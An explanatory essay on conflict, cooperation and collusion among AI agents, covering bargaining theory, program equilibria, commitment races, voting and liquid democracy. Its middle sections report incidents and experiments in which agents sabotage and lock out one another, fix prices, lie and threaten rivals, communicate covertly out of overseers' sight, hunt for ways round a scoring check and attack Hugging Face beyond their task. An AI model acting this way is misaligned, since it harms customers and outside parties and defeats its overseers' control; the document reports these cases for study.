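A rising power can sometimes help itself by giving away some of its strength. If B gave A enough chips to keep A's chance of winning at 0.5, A would have no reason to fight. B could then end up with about 0.55, compared with 0.36 from a conflict. The gift has to be hard to take back. A copy of B's best model might qualify, because B couldn't be sure of deleting every copy that A made.

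A large advantage from attacking first creates a similar problem. Suppose two equal rivals each win 60 per cent of the time if they attack and 40 per cent if the other attacks, and conflict again destroys a tenth of what they are dividing. Each can expect 0.54 from attacking, so keeping both peaceful would take at least 1.08, and there is only 1 to share. Cyberattacks might work this way if surprise matters a lot. Fearon thinks that such advantages usually make other causes of war worse and are rarely enough to cause war on their own.

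His other main explanation for war is that each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians, because explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. A developer trying to prove that its agents could break into a rival's systems could face the same difficulty, since revealing the weaknesses would let the rival repair them.

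*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one of them develops superintelligence. It considers the commitment problem the more important explanation. The model supports this concern, but Fearon's reading of history is more cautious. He thinks fear of a rival's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably would not have caused the war on its own.

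### Agents that can read each other's code

B needs a way to commit now to how it will act next year. AI agents might be able to do this in a way that states can't, by showing others the program that will make their decisions.

In the prisoner's dilemma over the lift, for example, Ruth could give the building a program that asks for two hours if Owen's program is identical to it, and for four hours otherwise. If Owen submits the same program, both households get 3. If he submits anything else, Ruth's program asks for four hours and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. Unlike the agreement in a repeated game, it works even if the two assistants meet only once.

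Requiring an identical program is fragile, because renaming one variable would end the cooperation. A more flexible program could search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. Two such programs will both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore has a proof, and the programs find it.

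The same reasoning can lead two programs to defect even when they seem designed to give each other the benefit of the doubt. Suppose each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, which here means padding its booking. If "both programs defect" had a proof, each would find it and defect. So a proof exists, and both defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use surprising results like these to argue that game theory still deals poorly with agents that can read each other's code, and they list ten open problems.

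Their results assume that each side can see exactly how the other makes decisions. Today's AI agents are far from meeting this assumption, because even if a developer published every parameter of a language model, another agent couldn't prove much about what the model will do. Unequal ability makes this worse, because the stronger agent may be able to predict the weaker one but not vice versa. The agents can reduce the problem by handing the decision to a short program that even the weaker one can check. For example, if a ten-line program makes the booking, Ruth's old assistant can check that program and doesn't need to understand Owen's new assistant.

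A more basic obstacle is that an agent might show one program and run another, so the other side needs evidence of which program is running. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof could provide this evidence for a small program. But full openness could reveal a party's plans and weaknesses, as it might have done for Japan.

Self-modification matters most for A and B. B could show A a program that hands over half of next year's unit, and then replace the program on New Year's Eve. A would be safer if a separate system controlled the computing and neither side could change its instructions. Even that wouldn't be enough if B became strong enough to take over the system by force. (Another possibility is for A and B to build a joint successor that serves both, which requires them to decide how it should weigh their interests.)

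### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't rule out a clash, their principals may still be able to make it less harmful. This is difficult because agents may clash more often once they know that a clash does less harm.

Suppose Ruth and Owen both want the lift at nine o'clock, and each assistant can insist or yield. If both insist, the building locks the lift until the manager arrives.

| | Owen's agent insists | Owen's agent yields |
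|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent insists** | −4, −4 | 3, 1 |
| **Ruth's agent yields** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken, and it has several equilibria. In two of them, one assistant always insists and the other always yields. In a third, each insists one time in six. They then clash one time in 36, and each household gets 1.83 on average.

Now the manager agrees to settle any clash by phone, which raises each household's payoff from a clash from −4 to 0. If the assistants take this into account, the third equilibrium changes so that each insists half the time and they clash one time in four. Making clashes less harmful therefore lowers each household's average payoff to 1.5.

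Ruth and Owen could avoid this by telling their assistants to keep treating the payoff from a clash as −4. The assistants would face the same decision as before, so they should behave the same way. The only change is that both households get 0 instead of −4 if the assistants clash. In the third equilibrium, this raises the average to 1.94.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It is safe because nobody has to predict which equilibrium the agents will choose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5. That choice would require a prediction, because whether the $5 is better for both depends on how they would have played.

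The method assumes that players will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and neither contains an action that is always worse than another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is reasonable for two assistants that follow their instructions, but less certain if one is clever enough to work out that the −4 is fictional and starts to insist more often.

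Agents of unequal power can still reach a safe Pareto improvement. If Owen's assistant would always have insisted and Ruth's would always have yielded, they still do so under the arrangement, and Owen still gets 3 and Ruth 1. A stronger party might therefore accept the arrangement, but the weaker party gains only if the assistants would otherwise have clashed.

Hidden code is a bigger threat. Ruth might secretly tell her assistant to treat a clash as harmless, or never to yield. This is a form of the strategic delegation described earlier. Owen would need a way to check her instructions, either in advance or afterwards with a penalty for cheating. If her assistant could rewrite its own goals, he would need to check it again after every change.

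*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method that doesn't require false payoffs. Each side submits a program that contains its normal strategy and can include a renegotiation clause. If the normal strategies would clash and both programs contain the clause, they switch to an outcome that is better for both, such as tossing a coin for the nine o'clock slot. This could tempt Ruth to choose a more stubborn normal strategy, since stubbornness would now be less risky for her. Researchers are still studying how widely safe Pareto improvements apply, as in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

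Lotteries don't solve the problem between A and B either. Instead of fighting, A and B could hold a lottery with the same odds and destroy nothing. A would expect 1.6 units instead of 1.44, and B would expect 0.4 instead of 0.36. But the loser of a lottery, unlike the loser of a fight, can still fight later. If A won, B could refuse to hand over next year's unit once it was stronger.

### Racing to commit first

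The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict. In the dispute over the nine o'clock slot, an assistant that visibly commits to insisting gets 3, because the other does better by yielding. Both therefore want to commit first. If both commit to insisting before either learns what the other has done, each gets −4.

In 2019, Kokotajlo described how an agent that cares only about results has a reason to make commitments as early as possible, before it has thought them through or learned much about its rivals. Some of those commitments may prove disastrous. He was particularly worried about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves, because they could make commitments that are very hard to undo.

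Greater ability doesn't reliably help an agent in a race to commit first. A faster agent can commit sooner, and one that can predict its rival can choose its demands better. But an agent too simple to understand a threat can't be influenced by it, so a weak agent can win against a strong one if it is obviously unable to change its demands. For example, if Owen's old booking program always insists on nine o'clock, Ruth's much better assistant can only yield or accept a clash.

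One reply is that a very intelligent system would see the danger and avoid it. Yudkowsky is more confident than Kokotajlo that a good solution exists. Kokotajlo hopes Yudkowsky is right but thinks an AI system might already be caught in a race by the time it is clever enough to find the solution.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could protect itself by refusing to model its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposed solution could still prevent disaster when the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly.

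A partial remedy is for agents to commit to a policy that makes greedy demands unprofitable, instead of committing to a fixed demand. Suppose Ruth's assistant considers an equal split of the £100 van saving fair, but Owen's assistant demands £60. Ruth's assistant could accept with a probability of 80 per cent. Owen's expected share would then be £48, less than the £50 he would get from an equal split. If Owen sincerely believes that £60 is fair, both lose some money on average, but they still reach a deal four times out of five, whereas they would never reach one if both made fixed demands for £60.

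This policy works only if the other side knows about it in time and takes it into account, and if the two sides' ideas of fairness are reasonably close. If Owen's assistant demanded £95, Ruth's would have to refuse nearly half the time to make the demand unprofitable.

Developers may also commit their systems to a bargaining policy without intending to. If they train an agent never to give in to threats, or always to insist on an equal split, they have chosen its policy before it meets any rivals. A later, more capable version might recognize that the policy was a mistake, but the training may have made it unwilling to change it.

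## Cooperation and collusion among AI agents in tests and incidents

Suppose the agents of two removal firms agree that one will take jobs north of the river and the other will take jobs to the south. If the agreement only stops two vans from turning up at the same address, it is coordination, which means fitting actions together for any purpose. If it also saves fuel and both firms lower their prices, it is cooperation, because the firms and their customers all gain. If the firms then charge customers £100 more because they no longer compete, it is collusion, because the agents have worked together at the customers' expense. Agents can also collude against their own principals, for example by vouching for each other's unfinished work.

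The agents might send the same messages in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to know who gains and who loses, and an agent that sees only its own firm's accounts may not know this either.

Dafoe, Hughes, Bachrach and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a research programme on how AI systems could cooperate better. They list four capacities that cooperation depends on:

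- Understanding means predicting what others will do and knowing what they want. Ruth's assistant needs to find out whether Owen cares about having the lift at nine.
- Communication means exchanging information that the other side can interpret and has reason to believe.
- Commitment means making promises or threats that others can rely on.
- Institutions are shared rules and arrangements, such as a booking system or a record of who has broken promises.

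Dafoe and colleagues warn that the same capacities can help agents collude or coerce others. Better communication, for instance, would help the removal firms' agents raise prices as well as save fuel.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents misunderstood one another. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes for each Claude model it tested. In each episode, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same software in a new programming language. Each copy was told to use a different language, and none knew at the start that the others existed.

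Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and wrote software that kept doing this automatically. Some disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one of the three agents locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to stop. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

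Mythos 5 was less peaceful than its figure suggests, because in some episodes a Mythos agent first won by force, then gave the others their access back and negotiated. A company whose software stopped working for an hour before the truce would probably still count that as harm. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

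Agents reached a truce once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language produced the best-performing software. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up their tasks.

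That contest is hard to classify. The three agents cooperated with one another, but two of them abandoned their instructions without asking the users who gave them. If all the users would have preferred a contest to endless sabotage, the agents were also cooperating on the users' behalf. If one user had a good reason to need another language, the agents settled the matter against that user's interests. Agents can avoid this problem by asking a human.

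The set-up made conflict likely, because the software could end up in only one language and each agent had enough access to lock the others out. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the damage. But the experiment shows that being similar isn't enough to make agents coordinate as easily as Hubinger expected.

### When everyone makes the same choice

Identical agents can interfere with each other even when they have nothing to compete for. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards.

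Anthropic also gave agents a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Without another way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

A simpler case shows why similarity among agents is a problem here. Suppose ten agents share a channel that carries one message a second and fails if two agents send at once. If all ten follow the rule "send now", nothing ever gets through. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of sending each second, a message gets through in about 39 per cent of seconds (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Taking turns would use every second, but the agents would need some way to agree on the order. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules, and notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

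### Price fixing

Sellers can profit greatly by making the same choice. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, in which firms sell the same product and compete on price. Each experiment had three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

In a single round of such a game, any seller charging more than cost could lose its customers to a rival charging a penny less, so prices should fall almost to cost. But when Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

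The agents still colluded when Anthropic removed every direct channel between them. They watched a public list of offers and matched one another's prices to the penny. Competition also drives sellers towards the same price, so matching prices alone do not prove collusion. Under collusion, unlike competition, the shared price stays well above cost.

Repeated play can make this worthwhile without any agreement. Suppose *n* sellers could share a total profit of *M* in each round, and another round follows with probability *p*. If anyone undercuts the others, a permanent price war leaves nobody with any profit. Keeping prices high is worth *M*/(*n*(1 − *p*)) to each seller, while undercutting slightly brings in about *M* once. Keeping prices high is at least as good when

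*p* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain collusion, three sellers need at least a two-in-three chance of another round, and eight need at least a seven-in-eight chance. More sellers therefore make collusion harder, though eight agents that expect to trade every day would easily meet the condition.

This happened at the customers' expense, but no agent had to betray its principal, since each was trying to earn money for its own side.

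Training can affect how readily agents collude. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Claude's behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed this training together with training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. However, an agent without such training may be easier for others to exploit.

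### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and many of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

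Two researchers from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, so most were copies of one another. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

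The discussion began when an agent whose task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the message board. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. After reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained this way, and they spent days looking for a way around that check. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about the scoring. But OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check, so this work gained them nothing.

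#### How the agents divided the work

The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. This agent became the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed on parts of the work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. These delegation chains were like Ruth's, except that no human had asked for the original work.

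During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and gave their peers separate areas to work on. The group also developed simple procedures, such as announcing a "hold" on something that several agents were using, or proposing an action and giving others time to veto it. When the agent responsible for a shared file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown and replaced the file when no one objected, and the first agent later thanked it.

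These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and others overwrote files that were on hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.

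Some agents took part in experiments that could end their own runs, so that the others would learn something. The coordinator had agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment but gave in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The volunteers may have given up less than it appears, since many agents believed the scoring program would fail them anyway. One described its prospects as "maybe already near zero". But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking help without giving any.

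#### What the agents wrote about scope and ethics

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it** | 97 |
| **Finding a solution or other agents' attempts** | 89 |
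| **Getting shared infrastructure or login details** | 66 |
| **Exploring an opportunity** | 44 |
| **Carrying out an assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Restarting the program in their own task** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined it.

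A few agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. In another case, an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But no agent tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

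Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents there weren't a random sample and may have been unusually easy to persuade. The investigation relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though copies of that model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught several of its errors late and could not rule out that it had misled them. This casts more doubt on their account of the agents' motives than on their count of the agents that sent messages.

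The agents were attempting to cooperate, but to OpenAI, which was their principal, and to Hugging Face, this was collusion. It is also good evidence for Hubinger's prediction that similar systems would coordinate easily, but the agents had unusually compatible goals. One agent passing its test didn't make it harder for another to pass, and a trick that fooled the scoring program could help them all. When Anthropic's agents rewrote software, one agent's success meant failure for the other two. Since the agents in each case were copies of a single model, whether their goals were compatible seems to explain their behaviour better than their similarity does.

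### Training that rewards teamwork

OpenAI thinks its own training contributed to the incident. It trains its most advanced models to divide work among a small number of subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised. One might leave a note for itself in a shared location, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this behavior.

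In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from training with the official tool, where working with other agents helps. That is plausible, but testing it properly would require training the same model with and without the tool.

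*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar explanation for why agents volunteered to end their own runs. Training that rewarded each agent only for its own score should have discouraged this. Suppose instead that training rewards the whole group, and that when an agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing gives up, the chances of 100 other agents rise by one percentage point each. On average, the group loses 0.1 passes and gains 1, so training would favour the sacrifice. The post infers from the agents' behaviour that OpenAI used this kind of training.

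If training on subagents is the main cause, developers can change that training. Anderson would be more worried if agents had learned to seek each other out simply because doing so helps with many tasks, since other developers' models would then probably learn it too. There is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Anderson cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

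The incident may not reflect how the same models behave for customers, because OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is OpenAI's own figure and comes from the same kind of test, so it doesn't establish how much the safeguards would help elsewhere.

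In one case, an agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on with the attack. An agent that asked who had the right to authorise it would have been harder to sway. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

But too much distrust would also be harmful, as two of Anthropic's experiments illustrate. In one, a Claude agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

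The other experiment gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Making these agents more suspicious might protect them from liars, but it would also make them less likely to listen to a member who has facts the others lack.

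### Dealing with a different model

Most of these agents dealt only with copies of themselves. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), a well-known earlier study, also tested agents only with their own copies, using a donor game. In each round, one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. All the agents do well if all are generous, but each does better in any one round by giving nothing. The most successful agents of each generation survived, and new agents could learn from their strategies.

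Vallinder and Hughes found that groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Only the Claude groups earned more when agents could pay to punish others. Results varied between repeated runs with the same model. All three models are now long out of date, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

A model that cooperates well with its copies may still do badly among other models. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma over the lift, some assistants stay honest until the other side pads, while others always pad. If any two assistants have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again after each encounter, the expected totals are as follows.

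| | Meets a conditionally honest assistant | Meets one that always pads |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditionally honest assistant** | 30 | 9 |
| **Assistant that always pads** | 14 | 10 |

Conditional honesty is the better strategy as long as more than about 6 per cent of the other assistants use it. If the chance of meeting again falls to 60 per cent, that threshold rises to half. If every assistant in an experiment were conditionally honest, they would always cooperate in both cases, so the experiment would not detect the difference in thresholds.

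The Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, came closer to testing agents with unfamiliar partners. It measured how well agents found opportunities for mutual gain with different partners, in situations ranging from negotiation to collective action problems. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. These agents are also old by 2026 standards.

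Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. This would reduce the problem of agents all making the same choice, but could make truces harder to reach. A truce needs everyone's agreement, so one Opus 4.6 agent that kept fighting could stop two Mythos 5 agents from settling. The stronger agents might then lock it out. When three equally capable agents fight over a piece of software, each has reason to fear being locked out next, but an agent far ahead of its rivals has less to fear and less reason to give back their access. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with old and new models from more than one developer would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

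## Voting, delegated votes and shared decisions among AI agents

Agents that can't all agree on a truce can vote instead, but the right voting rule depends on whether the question has a right answer. A vote on whether a removal firm's insurance certificate is genuine pools the agents' judgments about a fact, while a vote on who gets the lift first combines their preferences.

### Majority votes about facts

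If 101 agents examine the certificate, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time. If each agent were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 2 per cent of the time, and adding more agents would reduce its accuracy further.

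Because language models often share mistakes, the agents' errors may not be independent. In the extreme case, all 101 agents always give the same answer, so the majority is right only as often as a single agent. The alternative is to give every vote to one expert agent that is right 80 per cent of the time.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority of 101 agents** | 98% | 60% |
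| **One expert decides** | 80% | 80% |

Most groups will fall between these extremes. If the agents all give the same answer on some certificates and judge the rest independently, the majority beats the expert as long as the shared answers cover less than about 47 per cent of certificates. Even with independent errors, a majority vote among three of these agents is right only 65 per cent of the time, and it takes 17 agents to match the expert.

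A group can often do better by giving its expert a few extra votes instead of all of them. Suppose nine agents make independent errors, and one is right 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. With one vote each, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If two of the weaker agents give their votes to the expert, this rises to 81 per cent. If four or more do so, the expert alone decides the outcome, and accuracy falls to 80 per cent. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) concludes more generally that a group does best when the number of votes each member holds reflects the quality of its information. But the members have to coordinate on who delegates to whom, and when they fail to, they may have reasons to delegate far too much.

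### Liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, each voter can vote directly or give its vote to another voter, who can pass on all the votes it holds. Ruth's assistant might give its vote on the certificate to an agent that knows about insurance, and that agent might give both votes to a specialist in removal firms. The German Pirate Party has used this system, and one member, a linguistics professor, received so many votes from others that his own vote was "like a decree".

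Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether delegation is guaranteed to improve on direct voting if voters delegate only to others who are more likely to be right. Even under this assumption, delegation can make the group less accurate. Suppose one agent is right 80 per cent of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time, with independent errors. In a large group, direct voting is almost certain to produce the right answer, but if everyone delegates to the best agent, the result is right only 80 per cent of the time. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) gives a similar example, in which accuracy drops from 99.7 to 73.1 per cent.

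Under a local delegation rule, each voter decides whether to delegate by looking only at the voters it knows. Kahng and colleagues proved that no such rule, however clever, can both improve accuracy by a worthwhile amount in some cases and limit any harm to an amount that shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

The proof starts from the fact that a rule can improve accuracy only if voters sometimes delegate. So there must be some situation where a voter delegates with a fixed probability, such as when it knows ten others and considers two of them better than itself. Kahng and colleagues construct a large group in which many voters are in that situation and all know the same two experts. They choose the rest of the group so that direct voting would almost certainly succeed, but would need correct votes from those who now delegate. If both experts are wrong, the whole group is wrong. With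 experts that are each right 80 per cent of the time, this happens 4 per cent of the time, however large the group is.

The voters in this example can't see the danger because each knows only its own neighbours. A central program can detect it and limit how many votes any delegate holds. Kahng and colleagues prove that such a program meets both of their conditions if the limit grows very slowly with the size of the group and no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong.

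Without that assumption about the voters, delegation can do harm even if no agent can cast more than two votes. Suppose two agents have yet to vote, and the other votes are so close that the right answer wins if either agent supports it. The weaker agent is right with probability 1/3 and the stronger, independently, with probability 2/3. If each casts its own vote, the right answer wins with probability 7/9. If the weaker agent delegates to the stronger, that probability falls to 6/9.

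### How likely is the bad case?

The impossibility proof shows that a harmful group exists for every local rule, but not how often such groups occur. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) models delegation as partly random and finds that it usually avoids harm. In one of its models, each voter delegates with the same probability, always to somebody more competent. As long as this probability is less than one, no delegate is likely to collect too large a share of the votes. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) summarises related work showing that delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting when voters choose delegates independently and have only a mild preference for better ones.

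AI agents may not choose delegates independently. If every assistant consults the same public ranking of models, they will all pick the same one. A new model with a clear lead would attract the most votes, which is the case Kahng and colleagues warn about. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises the same concern about one capable agent that collects votes from many users. It also reports two experiments by Campbell and colleagues, in which participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted and did worse than they would have by majority vote. This is second-hand evidence about people, and AI agents might be better at judging when to keep their votes.

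A delegate that is better on average can still be a bad choice. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose members choose their delegates before some public information arrives, such as an audit or a misleading news report, and vote afterwards. The information makes some voters more reliable and others less so.

For example, suppose 900 old agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, whether the report they read is accurate or misleading. Another 100 new agents are each right 95 per cent of the time after an accurate report and 30 per cent of the time after a misleading one, so they average 62.5 per cent if both kinds of report are equally common. When all 1,000 agents vote directly, the majority is almost always right. If the old agents instead delegate their votes evenly among the new ones, the majority is almost always right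 after an accurate report but almost always wrong after a misleading one. Delegation therefore cuts the group's accuracy to about 50 per cent, even though the new agents are more accurate on average and none of them holds more than ten votes.

Gilbert and colleagues' safest remedy is to delegate only to agents that are better in both cases. Where this rule allows delegation, it has the same guarantees as in simpler models, but it may allow very little. They also analyse a looser rule that accepts a delegate that is better in one case and only slightly worse in the other, though this rule needs separate limits on how concentrated the votes become. Both rules assume that agents have reliable information about who is better in each case. To get that information for AI agents, somebody would have to test models on misleading inputs as well as measure their average accuracy.

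Developers can also use delegated votes to combine several answers from language models. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), which describes itself as the first work to do this, treats each group of answers as a voter that trusts other groups according to how similar their texts are. Trusting similar answers is risky when models share errors, because a common mistake will look trustworthy.

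### Combining preferences

Suppose Ruth, Owen and a third neighbour, Mina, hire one large van together. Their assistants have to choose when it should arrive.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's assistant** | 8:00 | 12:00 | 16:00 |
| **Owen's assistant** | 12:00 | 16:00 | 8:00 |
| **Mina's assistant** | 16:00 | 8:00 | 12:00 |

Two of the three assistants prefer eight o'clock to noon, two prefer noon to four o'clock, and two prefer four o'clock to eight. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each assistant's own preferences are consistent. If the assistants vote between eight o'clock and noon, and then between the winner and four o'clock, four o'clock wins. Whichever time is introduced last will win, so an orchestrator that sets the order of the votes can choose the result without voting.

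The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Social choice, the theory of turning many individual preferences or judgments into one collective decision, largely grew out of his theorem. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that does all of the following:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, without circles, whatever rankings the individuals have.
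- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on what they think of other options.

The only rules that do all this are dictatorships, in which one individual's preferences always decide. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that groups can't make good decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual response is to let opinions about other options affect how the group ranks A and B. Many rules do this, but they can produce different winners, as the paper's example with 23 voters shows.

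| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| **4** | A, B, C |
| **4** | A, C, B |
| **9** | B, C, A |
| **4** | C, A, B |
| **2** | C, B, A |

Agents that agree to vote also need to agree on a method, because different methods can choose different winners from the same votes. In an example with 23 voters and three options, instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time, and the results form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The method ignores the narrowest of these results, so B wins.

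### Manipulating the vote

Voters can also gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose three assistants rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and the group uses the average. Two give it a 6. The third would honestly rate it 3, but by reporting 0 it lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to its own opinion. If the group used the median, the result would be 6 either way. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate here because each assistant only wants the result to be close to its own rating. Conitzer and colleagues note that, in general, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

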